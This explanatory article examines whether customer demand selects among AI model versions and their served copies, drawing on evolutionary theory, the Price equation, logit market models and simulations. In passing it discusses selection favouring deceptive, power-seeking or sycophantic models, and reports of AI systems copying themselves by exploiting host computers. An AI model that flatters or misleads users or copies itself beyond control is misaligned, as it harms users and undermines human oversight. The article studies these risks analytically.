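# How demand for AI models changes the number of copies of their weights that are served

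## Weight files, served copies and the demand that links them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is in practice a very large file of numbers. Training sets the numbers, and the developer normally leaves them fixed after release. An operator loads the file onto specialised chips in data centres and sells access to people using an app and to programs sending requests over a network. If customers send more requests, the operator usually needs more chips running that model, and so more copies of its file in memory. If few people use a model, the operator eventually gives its chips to another. Several writers have compared this to natural selection, with customers as the environment. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on which of several things is counted as multiplying.

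A *weight file* is the stored numbers, or weights, that make up a trained model. Copying the file copies the model exactly. A *model version* is one fixed weight file that a developer releases on a given date under a given name. A family name such as GPT-4 covered several versions. A *served copy*, which engineers call a replica, is one complete set of a version's weights, loaded on chips and used to answer requests. It often spans several chips, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, more than a single chip normally holds. A *running instance* is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model working through a task in many steps), that chips compute using a served copy.

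Many running instances share one served copy because answering a question does not alter the weights. What differs between two conversations is the text so far, plus some intermediate results that the chips keep for each conversation separately. To produce the next token, a word or piece of a word, the chips have to read weights out of memory, and for a single conversation that reading takes up most of the time. Having read them, the chips can apply the same weights to hundreds of other conversations at little extra cost. Engineers call this batching. Suppose a served copy can write 20,000 tokens a second in total, and each conversation that is waiting for text receives 50 a second. The copy then handles 400 conversations at once. But people spend most of a chat reading and typing. If a conversation needs new text only a twentieth of the time it is open, 8,000 open conversations fit on the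 one copy. (The figures are invented; real ones vary a great deal with the model and the length of the text.)

So the number of running instances is a poor guide to the number of copies. OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the figure as an example of many instances that a single fault could bring down together. The figure doesn't show how many served copies the agents used. Lo and Zhao also use "instance" differently, to mean a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, which is closer to a served copy than to a conversation.

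### Replicators and interactors

Biologists were similarly confused about what natural selection selects. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that in sexual species it must be genes, because genes persist as copies over many generations and organisms do not. Stephen Jay Gould and others replied that selection acts only on whole animals, never directly on genes. The philosopher David Hull proposed in 1980 that the two sides were describing different roles. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) gives Hull's definitions in their later wording. A replicator "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. When moths in sooty districts turned dark, the genes were the replicators and the moths were the interactors.

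On the natural reading for AI, weight files are replicators and running instances are interactors. Users interact with an instance, never with the file, and their conversations do not change the file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes the same division in a set-up where programs copy and mutate a small model's weights. The weights serve as the genome and the text they produce as the phenotype, which selection acts on. A random error in the text can make an organism less successful, but its offspring do not inherit the error. Similarly, an operator may lose a customer over a bad answer, but the next conversation still starts from the same weights.

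Engineers and their software copy the weights, so none of this requires a model to copy itself or to have any tendency to. The geneticist Richard Lewontin similarly said that genes cannot make themselves any more than they can make a protein; the cell's machinery builds new genes, using the old ones as templates. In the weak sense of "replicator", which according to Godfrey-Smith nobody objects to, something qualifies if any mechanism copies it.

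The reading's claim about the interactor is weaker. Buyers usually react to months of conversations rather than a single one, and also to the app, the brand and the bill, so there is a fair case for calling the whole product the interactor.

People also disagree about what the replicator is. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel holds that it is the "specific traits and patterns of weights" that make a model more likely to be copied, rather than the whole model. On that view, a trait can spread through retraining or imitation while the file it started in disappears. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes whole trained models as the units. It assumes that the better a line of models does in deployment, the more often people copy, keep, fine-tune or build on it. It concedes that its full set of assumptions is more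 plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market. The file is the better unit for counting because operators load and delete whole files, but a count of files misses whatever a retired version passes on to its successor. Copying only changes the mix of files in service, and new variants have to come from training.

### From performance to retirement

According to the argument that demand governs copying, the performance of running instances affects which models buyers choose, those choices affect traffic, traffic affects how many copies are served, and the number of served copies affects how long it takes for a model to be retired. Any of these effects may fail to occur.

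Performance can influence people only if they can see it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) lists being useful, followed by merely appearing useful, among the traits that lead people to adopt a product. A programmer whose code fails its tests finds out within minutes, but someone who asks for a summary of a long contract may never learn what the summary left out.

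Buyers' choices depend considerably on perceived quality. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used data from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and found that perceived quality tracks benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can take in at once. People's tastes also differed significantly, mainly in style (tone, length, readability and formatting), so two buyers can agree on which version is more capable and still choose different ones.

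Choosing a version adds to its traffic (the tokens or requests it processes in a given time) only if the buyer's requests reach it. Many buyers choose an app rather than a version. If the app's software sends easy questions to a cheaper model, a buyer's satisfaction with the expensive model increases the cheaper model's traffic.

When traffic rises, operators normally serve more copies, often using autoscaling software, which adds and removes copies as load changes. If there is a shortage of chips, the number of copies stays the same, and the operator has to let requests queue, limit each customer's use or raise the price.

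A version is retired when its operator stops serving it to the public. This will probably happen sooner if the version gets little traffic, because the operator could earn more by using the chips for something else. To free chips for a successor, an operator may also retire a version that people still like. The weight file can stay in storage, so a retired version may still exist with no served copies.

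### Who has argued that demand selects models

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the best-known version of the idea in 2023. He took three conditions from Lewontin: members of a population vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. He argued that AI development meets all three. He supported the third with an observation about commerce, that "products with more demand propagate further and faster". His example was web browsers. Users moved to Chrome as it gained features, while Internet Explorer, which Microsoft had prevented users from removing, grew slow and incompatible until Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Hendrycks also counts rivals' imitation of a successful design as propagation, so his use of the term is much broader than copying a weight file. He worried mainly about which traits would prevail, and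 he expected deception and power-seeking to be among them.

Within weeks, Marginal Revolution, the economics blog of Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, published a reply titled *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). It called for a formal model in place of verbal argument, and said the model should include the fact that, at least early on, "humans will reproduce and recommend those AIs that please them". As evidence, it cited people's preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5.

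In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) agreed that choices by developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people use, ban or copy. But they considered training the most salient selection pressure on the leading systems, and wrote that replacing models based on their performance after release "could become more relevant in future".

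Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (March 2026) gives the fullest account of the consumer's part. A customer who prefers OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's brings OpenAI revenue, may sway other customers, and helps to finance infrastructure around the model. A satisfied customer also buys the next generation. In this sense a model "reproduces" when its consumers are happy, which, according to the post, should favour usefulness but also sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Military buyers would favour obedience. Revenue pays for serving more copies of the current weight file, but also for training the file that will replace it. The post does not separate these two effects, which can work against each other.

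The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects to calling any of this natural selection in the dangerous sense. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that a world of freely copied models, with many people choosing among them for different reasons, is more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, many of them unaware that they were breeding anything. This disagreement matters more for predicting which traits will spread than for predicting the number of copies, because both sides accept that human choices have so far largely determined which models multiply.

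Analogies cannot show how strongly they do so. Lo and Zhao come closest to quantifying it by defining a "yield", the number of new instances that the revenue and attention from one existing instance can finance in a normal cycle of training and deployment. However, they assume the yield in their equations and do not estimate it from any company's accounts.

### Difference, cause and size

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether some weight files are copied more than others, whether differences in performance cause this, and how large that effect is.

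Some model versions are clearly copied more than others, since operators retire some and keep serving others. The cause is harder to establish. If a new version has four times the traffic of last year's, it is probably more capable, but it may also be cheaper, and the app may now select it by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* records Dawkins's distinction between active replicators, which influence their own chance of being copied, and passive ones, which do not. A weight file that spread purely because of a default setting would be passive, however many copies it had.

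The size of demand's effect depends on which step between demand and served copies one measures. If traffic to a model version doubles, the version might need only 50% more copies when the existing ones have room for larger batches, and no more when the extra requests come at night, while chips are idle.

Theory can define selection among served copies, for instance with the Price equation, which separates the effect of unequal copying from other changes in a population's average, but it cannot establish that the market meets the definition. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the copying rule, which builds in both the difference in copying and its cause. The results show how fast a rule of a given strength changes the population. Tests of serving systems are real experiments, but only on the link between load and the number of replicas. An engineer can double the load and count the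 replicas, but the test doesn't explain why customers would send that load.

Services that sell access to many models record usage by version, and researchers can compare these records with benchmark scores to estimate how strongly usage is associated with performance. The estimate is for traffic rather than copies, and it also reflects whatever else makes capable models popular, such as being new. Price cuts allow a cleaner estimate of the effect of price, because if the weight file stays the same while its price falls, performance cannot explain the jump in usage. Even then, the timing of the cut can distort the estimate, since a company may cut its price just when a competitor has started taking its customers.

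Operators know how many copies they serve and can choose whether to publish the number. Buyer surveys add only the reasons buyers give, which may not be the reasons they acted on. Retirement schedules give firm dates, which can be used to compare how long versions lasted, but a date alone does not show whether a version was retired because demand was low or because a successor was ready.

Outsiders can count copies of the file itself only for open-weight models, whose files anyone may download and run. bturtel points to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where the most popular have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. These counts are very clear evidence that some models are copied more than others, but much weaker evidence of how many copies are served, because some downloaded files are never used to answer a request and one download can supply a thousand chips.

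## Theory: what selection among served models means and how to measure it

Hendrycks took his three-part test for natural selection (variation, heredity and different rates of spread) from a 1970 paper by Lewontin, which *The Selfish Machine* quotes. For Lewontin, heredity means that offspring resemble their parents in how much each contributes to later generations. The conditions do not mention DNA or specify who or what does the selecting.

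Served copies seem to pass the test for selection easily. Operators serve many versions at once, some versions gain copies while others lose them, and a new copy has exactly the same weights as the old ones, so it should please or annoy customers in the same way. But the test shows only whether selection is occurring, not how strong it is. Applying it also means treating a newly loaded copy as offspring, which is doubtful.

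### The Price equation

George Price, an American population geneticist, published an equation in 1970 that does give a size. In the form used by *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is some trait of a served copy, such as the capability of its model version, and z̄ is the average of z over all served copies. Δz̄ is the change in that average over a period, say a month. A copy's fitness, W, is the number of copies of its file at the end of the month for each one at the start. A copy that keeps running, as most do, counts as one of its own descendants. Relative fitness, w, is W divided by its average over the population, so w is 1 for a version whose copies grew in number exactly as fast as the whole market. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z across copies, which is positive if copies with more of the trait tend to multiply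 faster. In the last term, Δz, without the bar, is the difference in z between a copy and its descendants, and E takes the average of w times Δz over the population.

Suppose an operator serves ten copies of model A, with capability 0, and ten of model B, with capability 1. A month later it serves five copies of A and 25 of B, so the average capability has risen from 0.50 to 0.83. Fitness is 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, with an average of 1.5. Dividing by this average removes the effect of the 50% growth in the total number of copies and gives relative fitnesses of 1/3 and 5/3. Their covariance with capability is 0.33, which accounts for the whole change in average capability.

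The covariance is the *selection differential*, the part of the change in the average that comes from some members being copied more than others. The second term is the transmission term. When files are copied exactly, Δz is zero for every copy, so the transmission term is zero and, as *The Price Equation Program* notes, the covariance is the total change. Demand for fixed files can therefore only change each file's share of the copies served, which can move the average towards the best model in service but not past it.

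The transmission term comes back if the operator changes the file. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to fit more copies on the same chips, usually at some cost in quality. If the 25 copies of B were compressed in this way and lost 0.1 of their capability, the new average would be 0.75, with a selection differential of 0.33 and a transmission term of −0.08. (One could equally treat the compressed file as a new version.)

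*Price's equation made clear* states that the equation is an identity that follows from definitions and does not predict what a population will do. It also doesn't explain why B gained copies, since the covariance would still be 0.33 if the reason were that an app made B the default. Predicting the covariance from capability requires a theory of how buyers choose.

### From buyers' choices to shares

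Economists' usual theory for this purpose is the logit model, and Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, apply it to model versions. In simplified form, each buyer gives each version i a score:

θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ + ε

The version's capability is kᵢ and its price per token is pᵢ. The capability coefficient θ and the price coefficient λ determine how much each of these matters. The last part, ε, is whatever is peculiar to this buyer and this version, such as prompts the buyer has already tuned for it. The buyer picks the version with the highest score. If ε varies independently across buyers and versions according to a particular bell-like curve (the type-I extreme value distribution), the shares are:

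sᵢ = exp(θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θkⱼ − λ ln pⱼ)

The sum runs over all versions on offer. A large θ means that peculiarities matter little compared with capability, so most buyers agree. Dividing one version's share by another's removes the sum:

sᵢ / sⱼ = exp(θ(kᵢ − kⱼ)) × (pⱼ / pᵢ)^λ

Time does not appear on the right-hand side. Since the weights are frozen, the capability gap between two versions is constant, and so the ratio of their shares stays the same as long as their prices do. The better version keeps a larger share, but its lead doesn't compound over time.

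Suppose three equally priced models have capabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, in standard deviations, and θ is 2.74, the value that Zhang and colleagues estimate from marketplace records. The exponentials of θ times capability are 1, 3.94 and 15.49, which give shares of about 5%, 19% and 76%. If the models had equal shares before buyers could tell them apart, average capability rises from 0.50 to 0.85, a selection differential of 0.35. This assumes that served copies are proportional to traffic, which is only roughly true. With λ at 0.69, also from Zhang and colleagues, doubling the price of the best model divides its exponential by 2^0.69, or 1.61. Its share falls to 66%, and the other two rise to 7% and 27%.

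The differential depends heavily on the baseline. It is 0.35 when measured from equal shares, but zero when measured from last month's shares in a market that has already settled, even though the best model still has fifteen times as many copies as the worst. A study that measures only monthly changes could therefore find no selection in a market where capability almost completely determines which models are served. It is better to report both figures and name the baseline for each.

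### How unequal the copying is

The geneticist James Crow introduced the *opportunity for selection*, which requires only copy counts, whereas a selection differential also requires a measured trait. It is the variance of relative fitness, or the variance of fitness divided by the square of mean fitness. *Measuring maternal line selection driven by differential survival in ex situ collections* uses it to monitor plant collections kept for conservation, in which some maternal lines survive better than others.

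The opportunity for selection is useful because, as *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* explains, it limits how much selection can change the average of any trait, including traits that nobody can measure. No trait's average can shift by more than the square root of the opportunity for selection, measured in standard deviations of that trait.

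In the three-model example, the relative fitnesses are 0.15, 0.58 and 2.27. Their variance is 0.84, so their standard deviation is 0.92. The standard deviation of capability is 0.41, and the product of the two standard deviations, 0.375, is the most that average capability could have risen. It rose by 0.355. Capability therefore accounts for nearly all of the inequality in copying, because nothing else differs between the models in this example. In a real market, a large opportunity for selection with a small differential would mean that something other than capability, such as price, defaults or brand, determined which files operators copied.

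### Entrants and compounding

Suppose a fourth model arrives with a capability of 1.5 at the same price. Its exponential is 60.9, so it takes 75% of the market. Each older model keeps a quarter of its previous share, which leaves them with 1.2%, 4.8% and 19%, in the same ratios as before. The logarithm of each older model's share falls by the same amount, −ln(1 − s), where s is the new model's share. Average capability rises from 0.85 to 1.34, but the average among the three older models stays the same.

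So in a settled logit market, at constant prices, average capability rises only when someone releases a better file. The basic Price equation does not account for that file, because it had no copies at the start of the month. Biologists handle the same problem by adding a term for immigrants. Alternatively, one can treat the new file as a descendant of its developer's previous one, and count the improvement in the transmission term.

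Zhang and colleagues derive how fast a version that never changes loses share as new versions steadily enter. If its rivals keep pace with the best available capability, which grows at rate g, a version with share s loses share at the rate θ(1 − s)g. They call this the Red Queen result, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If g were one standard deviation a year (an invented figure), a version with 10% of the market would have less than 1% after a year. Even if all proprietary developers stopped improving their models, those models would still lose share to open-weight models that kept improving.

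The logit formula implies that a new model reduces every incumbent's share by the same proportion, but buyers may not behave this way. A new coding model probably takes more traffic from other coding models than from models used for translation. Zhang and colleagues also estimate a nested logit, which lets some versions compete more closely with each other than with the rest.

The *replicator equation*, which biologists use for populations that reproduce, gives a very different long-run picture:

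dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The left-hand side is the rate at which type i's share changes, fᵢ is the type's own growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate across the population. Because sᵢ multiplies the right-hand side, a fitter type's gains produce further gains, and the ratio between two types' shares grows exponentially for as long as their growth rates differ. In the table, the three models start with equal shares, which change each month according to each rule. For the replicator equation, each model's monthly growth rate is θ times its capability.

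| Shares of the three models (%) | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | 33, 33, 33 | 5, 19, 76 | 5, 19, 76 | 5, 19, 76 |
| Replicator equation | 33, 33, 33 | 5, 19, 76 | 0.4, 6, 94 | 0.03, 1.6, 98.4 |

After one month the two rules are indistinguishable, and because real buyers take time to switch, telling the rules apart takes even longer. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, only a fraction of buyers reconsider their choice each week, so a version's log share moves only part of the way towards its logit value. If 10% reconsidered each week, half of the adjustment would take nearly seven weeks, and during that time the better version would keep gaining, as the replicator equation predicts. To distinguish the rules, one would have to follow two frozen versions at constant prices for long enough to see whether the ratio of their shares levels off.

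### Whether another served copy is offspring

The difference between the two rules is whether copies produce copies. Botanists have a similar problem deciding what to count. A grove of quaking aspen may have thousands of trunks, all sprouting from one root system that grew from one seed. Botanists call each trunk a *ramet* and everything that came from the seed a *genet*. A new trunk is a birth if one counts ramets, but only growth of the same plant if one counts genets. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that a field of genetically identical dandelions is best seen as a single individual in many pieces, like a very spread-out tree.

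A model version is like the genet, and its served copies are like the ramets. On this view, adding served copies is growth, and a birth occurs only when a developer trains or fine-tunes a new file. *The Selfish Machine* lists growth without clearly defined reproduction events among the marginal cases of natural selection and gives empires as an example.

In one respect, served copies are even further from reproduction than aspen trunks. An aspen sprouts from roots that existing trunks feed, so a larger grove can usually put up more trunks. But operators normally load each served copy from a master file in storage, much as a printer makes every copy of a book from the same plates. If the chips are available, a version with one copy running can therefore go to a thousand as easily as a version with 500. And if an operator doubles the copies of a model with no increase in traffic, the autoscaling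 software will remove the extra ones.

Having more copies could still increase demand for a model, which would in turn lead to more copies. More copies may mean faster answers, and a popular model gets more tutorials, compatible tools and recommendations. Suppose that each month's log ratio between two versions equals θ times the capability gap, plus γ times the previous month's log ratio. If γ is 0, this is the logit rule. If γ is 1, the capability gap adds the same amount to the log ratio every month, which gives the replicator equation. If γ is between 0 and 1, the lead grows for a while and then levels off. At γ = 0.5, the log ratio settles at twice its logit value, so a gap of half a standard deviation leads to a ratio of about 15 instead of 4. How close the market comes to Darwinian competition among copies therefore depends partly on γ, which researchers could in principle estimate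 from usage records.

### Conditions for a Darwinian population of models

If births happen only when developers make new files, it is natural to look for evolution among lines of models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* does this formally. It treats the training of a single model as development, like the growth of an embryo, rather than as evolution. Its table of equivalents lists fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and next-generation training as reproduction, but does not include loading another served copy.

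Its Proposition 43 gives four conditions for a Darwinian population of models. First, descendant models inherit substantial structure from their parents, whether weights, architecture, training recipe or data. Second, inherited changes make lineages differ in which states of the world their models can tell apart. Third, people are more likely to copy, keep or build on a lineage the more successful it is in deployment. Fourth, that success depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks. These conditions amount to heredity, variation and differential reproduction, so the proposition nearly restates Lewontin's conditions.

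Proposition 44 requires considerably stronger assumptions, but it also yields a prediction. Each lineage must keep a fixed encoding (its way of sorting states of the world) during the period studied. Its fitness must depend only on how well that encoding performs in deployment, and not on how common the lineage already is. The chance of becoming a parent must be proportional to fitness. Offspring must inherit the parent's encoding apart from random changes that follow a fixed set of probabilities, and the next state of the population must depend only on the present one. Under these conditions, the population follows the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model in genetics in which each generation draws its parents at random with these fitness-based chances. Selection then pushes the population towards models that make fewer avoidable prediction errors, but only as far as the available mutations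 allow.

The logit market fails the second of these requirements when applied to served copies, because a version's growth rate depends on how common it already is. A version with 90% of traffic and a logit share of 76% will shrink, while an equally capable version with 50% of traffic and the same logit share will grow.

For lineages, *Task Ecologies* separates harmless departures from serious ones. Developers who copy each other's methods, or aim for improvements instead of waiting for lucky ones, may only speed up the search. The search could lead somewhere different if fitness depends so strongly on what else is on the market that the ranking changes, if the tasks people use models for shift rapidly, or if engineering aims at something other than deployment performance. The commercial market probably has all three to some degree. A developer with a weak model and plenty of money can train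 a strong successor, and a developer can abandon a popular line for reasons of cost or law. *Task Ecologies* presents its result as a framework for hypotheses and controlled experiments, and tests it on populations of very small models.

### Domestication and the reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they object to what Hendrycks infers from this. Dog breeding satisfies the conditions too, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Boudry and Friederich expect selfishness to result from *blind* selection. In their view, Hendrycks starts from the broad definition of selection, which covers breeding, but reaches a conclusion that only the narrow one supports.

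Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Today's models meet that standard, since people decide which to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated does not mean safe, as some breeds of fighting dog show. Market competition doesn't change their conclusion, because consumers do the selecting and what spreads depends on what they want. Air travel, for example, became safer under fierce competition, partly because passengers cared about crashes and partly because of regulation. As Boudry wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports this view and warns that selection for pleasing users favours sycophancy, which can reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs.

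Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even the breeder scenario can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and tests may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. It adds that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers, and that such self-copying could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

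In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. He also argues that a deceptive model has no stake in its deception, because once the model is deployed, its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

I think that last claim is too strong if demand governs copying.

A version that keeps its customers by flattering or misleading them gains traffic, and therefore copies, so that trait would have a positive covariance with fitness in the Price equation. But the weights don't change as a result, so the trait cannot build up over time unless the developer trains a successor on what pleased users. The point from Müller and colleagues about outward behaviour also applies to customers, who cannot select against a failure that almost none of them has seen.

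Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. For served copies, a threshold could be set on the fraction that no operator chose to start.

### Machines that build machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes model a market in which copies do produce copies. Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software allocates the first h units of output to new machines, each carrying the same software, and the rest to goods for people. Software with h = 1 is efficient, because the machine replaces itself once and everything else goes to consumers. A copying error might produce software with h slightly above 1, and Ely and Szentes ask whether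 market prices keep it from spreading.

If buyers can see exactly which software a machine runs, the price of machines with h above 1 can fall to zero, and firms then have no reason to spend electricity on building more of them. If buyers cannot see the software, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, so those with h above 1 multiply faster. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

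Surprisingly, the same happens if buyers can see almost everything. Suppose they observe the number of machines that a machine produced, plus a random error of at most a in either direction. Any reading up to 1 + a could have come from an efficient machine. Even if buyers destroyed all the offspring of every machine with a higher reading, software of type h would still multiply each generation by at least:

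h × G(1 + a − h)

Here G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. Suppose the largest possible error is 0.1 and errors follow a triangular distribution, with small errors more likely than large ones. Software with h = 1.01 makes 1% more copies of itself and buyers catch it only 0.5% of the time, so it grows by about 0.5% a generation. Software with h = 1.02 makes 2% more copies, but buyers catch it 2% of the time, which cancels the advantage. Better measurement reduces the size of the deviations that can spread but never eliminates them, because the risk of detection falls faster than the gain as deviations become small. The proof depends on errors near the maximum being very rare. If the error were equally likely to take any value up to a sharp limit, a small deviation would carry a proportionate risk of detection, and the argument would fail for precise measurements.

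The result has little direct bearing on served copies as long as operators load them from a master file, because a popular model does not copy its own weights onto new chips. It would become relevant if companies let AI agents choose which models to deploy and those agents even slightly favoured their own version. The number of new copies would then depend on the number already running, as in the replicator equation.

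### Selection among firms

Economists have looked for this kind of selection among companies for decades. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter simulated industries in which profitable firms invested and expanded while unprofitable ones contracted. Stanley Metcalfe later modeled market shares with the replicator equation, using a firm's efficiency as its fitness. He also adapted a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. *The Price Equation Program* obtains Fisher's theorem by making fitness itself the trait, so that the covariance becomes a variance. In Metcalfe's version, the more firms differ in their costs, the faster competition lowers the industry's average cost.

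The data support the idea only weakly. In a 2010 paper, Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and co-authors studied French and Italian manufacturers and found that more productive firms were generally more profitable, but that both productivity and profitability were at most weakly related to growth. In 2015, Dosi and other co-authors extended the comparison to more European countries and the United States. They found that a firm's growth was more closely related to recent changes in its productivity than to its level of productivity. Industries became more productive mainly because existing firms improved, and shifts in market share toward better firms contributed only a little.

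Selection may be stronger among model versions than among manufacturers. A manufacturer needs years to build a factory, and its customers may have to redesign their own products to change supplier. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues study, a buyer changes models by editing one string of text. However, those records exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which may behave more like the manufacturers' customers. Firms also improve internally, and this accounts for the largest part of productivity growth in the manufacturing studies. Such improvement corresponds to the transmission term in the Price equation, which is zero for a frozen weight file.

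## Simulations: populations of models under copying rules set by the experimenter

The experimenter writes the copying rule, but a simulation can still show what else changes along with the trait the rule selects for. Some of the simulations below copy prompts, and others copy customers' choices of model, training recipes, or weights.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete example. It simulates a market of 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question. A run lasted 25 rounds, and in each round all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

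An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token condition, it instead paid one unit for each token it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and chose a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation", and a new agent started with the new prompt. The agents did not know how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The instructions for rewriting prompts did not mention payment either.

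In a third, neutral condition without money, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of randomly chosen parents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

At first, an average agent lost about the same amount in both markets. In the accuracy condition, it got 37% of answers right, so it lost about 215 units a round. In the token condition, it wrote 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units a round. At either rate, it would go bankrupt in about the fifth round. To break even, it needed to get 80% of answers right in the accuracy condition, or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token condition.

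| Average over ten runs | Accuracy condition | Token condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

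By the end, prompts in the accuracy condition contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations", and those in the token condition contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy collapsed in the token condition because the model needs to write out its working to get long multiplications right, not because the market penalised correct answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens per answer and accuracy was 0.82. The collapse also required a customer who pays for wrong answers, so it is more likely for work that buyers rarely check.

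It is safer to measure selection against the neutral condition than against round 1, because accuracy rose in the neutral condition too, although the rise was not statistically significant over ten runs (p = 0.12). It may have risen because models tend to make a prompt more elaborate when they rewrite it, a bias that belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. Compared with the neutral condition, paying for accuracy raised accuracy by 27 percentage points (p = 0.04) and charging for tokens lowered it by 57 (p = 0.005). Answers were longer in the accuracy condition than in the neutral one, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

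The lineage counts measure the copying directly. In the neutral condition, two thirds of the founding lineages disappeared by chance, so unequal copying in a population this small is weak evidence of selection. The token condition had the same replacement rate but ended with 1.3 lineages on average. In eight of its ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The accuracy condition ended with 5.1 lineages, but far fewer agents were replaced, probably because most of them became profitable. An agent that is right 94% of the time gains 70 units a round, whereas one that writes 160 tokens still loses 60 in the token market.

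All the agents used the same weights, served by Anthropic, and the program copied only prompts. The winning prompts could have changed the number of served copies only through traffic, which could have shifted because tokens per answer rose by 42% in one market and fell by 48% in the other. So the experiment shows that payment can drive the copying of prompts, but it doesn't show that demand leads to more copies of weights. It also suggests one reason why demand might have less of this effect than expected. Better prompts raised accuracy from 37% to 94% with the same weights, and a customer who can gain that much by rewriting a prompt has less reason to switch models.

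### Markets in which customers choose between models

Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, made fixed models compete for traffic. They first scored seven models on 500 factual questions. Then they simulated ten users, five of whom asked a question at each step. Each user usually picked a model based on their current preferences, occasionally tried another, and updated those preferences depending on whether the answer was correct. Six models competed for 100 steps, then the seventh joined for another 100.

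Kim and colleagues compared each model's traffic with a "fair share" proportional to its benchmark score. The fair share for Qwen3, the best of the seven models, was 28.9%. Qwen3 received 57.8% of the traffic in the second half when it was in the market from the start, and 36.0% when it entered late. The proportional standard is arbitrary, but the difference between the two runs does not depend on it. Qwen3 had 3.7 times the traffic of the second-best model, Kimi K2.5, when it had a head start and 1.2 times when it did not. Under the logit rule, the ratio would have been the same in both runs, because the models' capabilities did not change and price did not affect users' choices.

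Users in this simulation tend to go back to a model that has already given them right answers, so early traffic leads to later traffic. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only ten users, and some models' shares fell almost to zero and then recovered. The 36.0% also includes the period when users were still discovering the new model. The simulation does not model how traffic affects the number of served copies.

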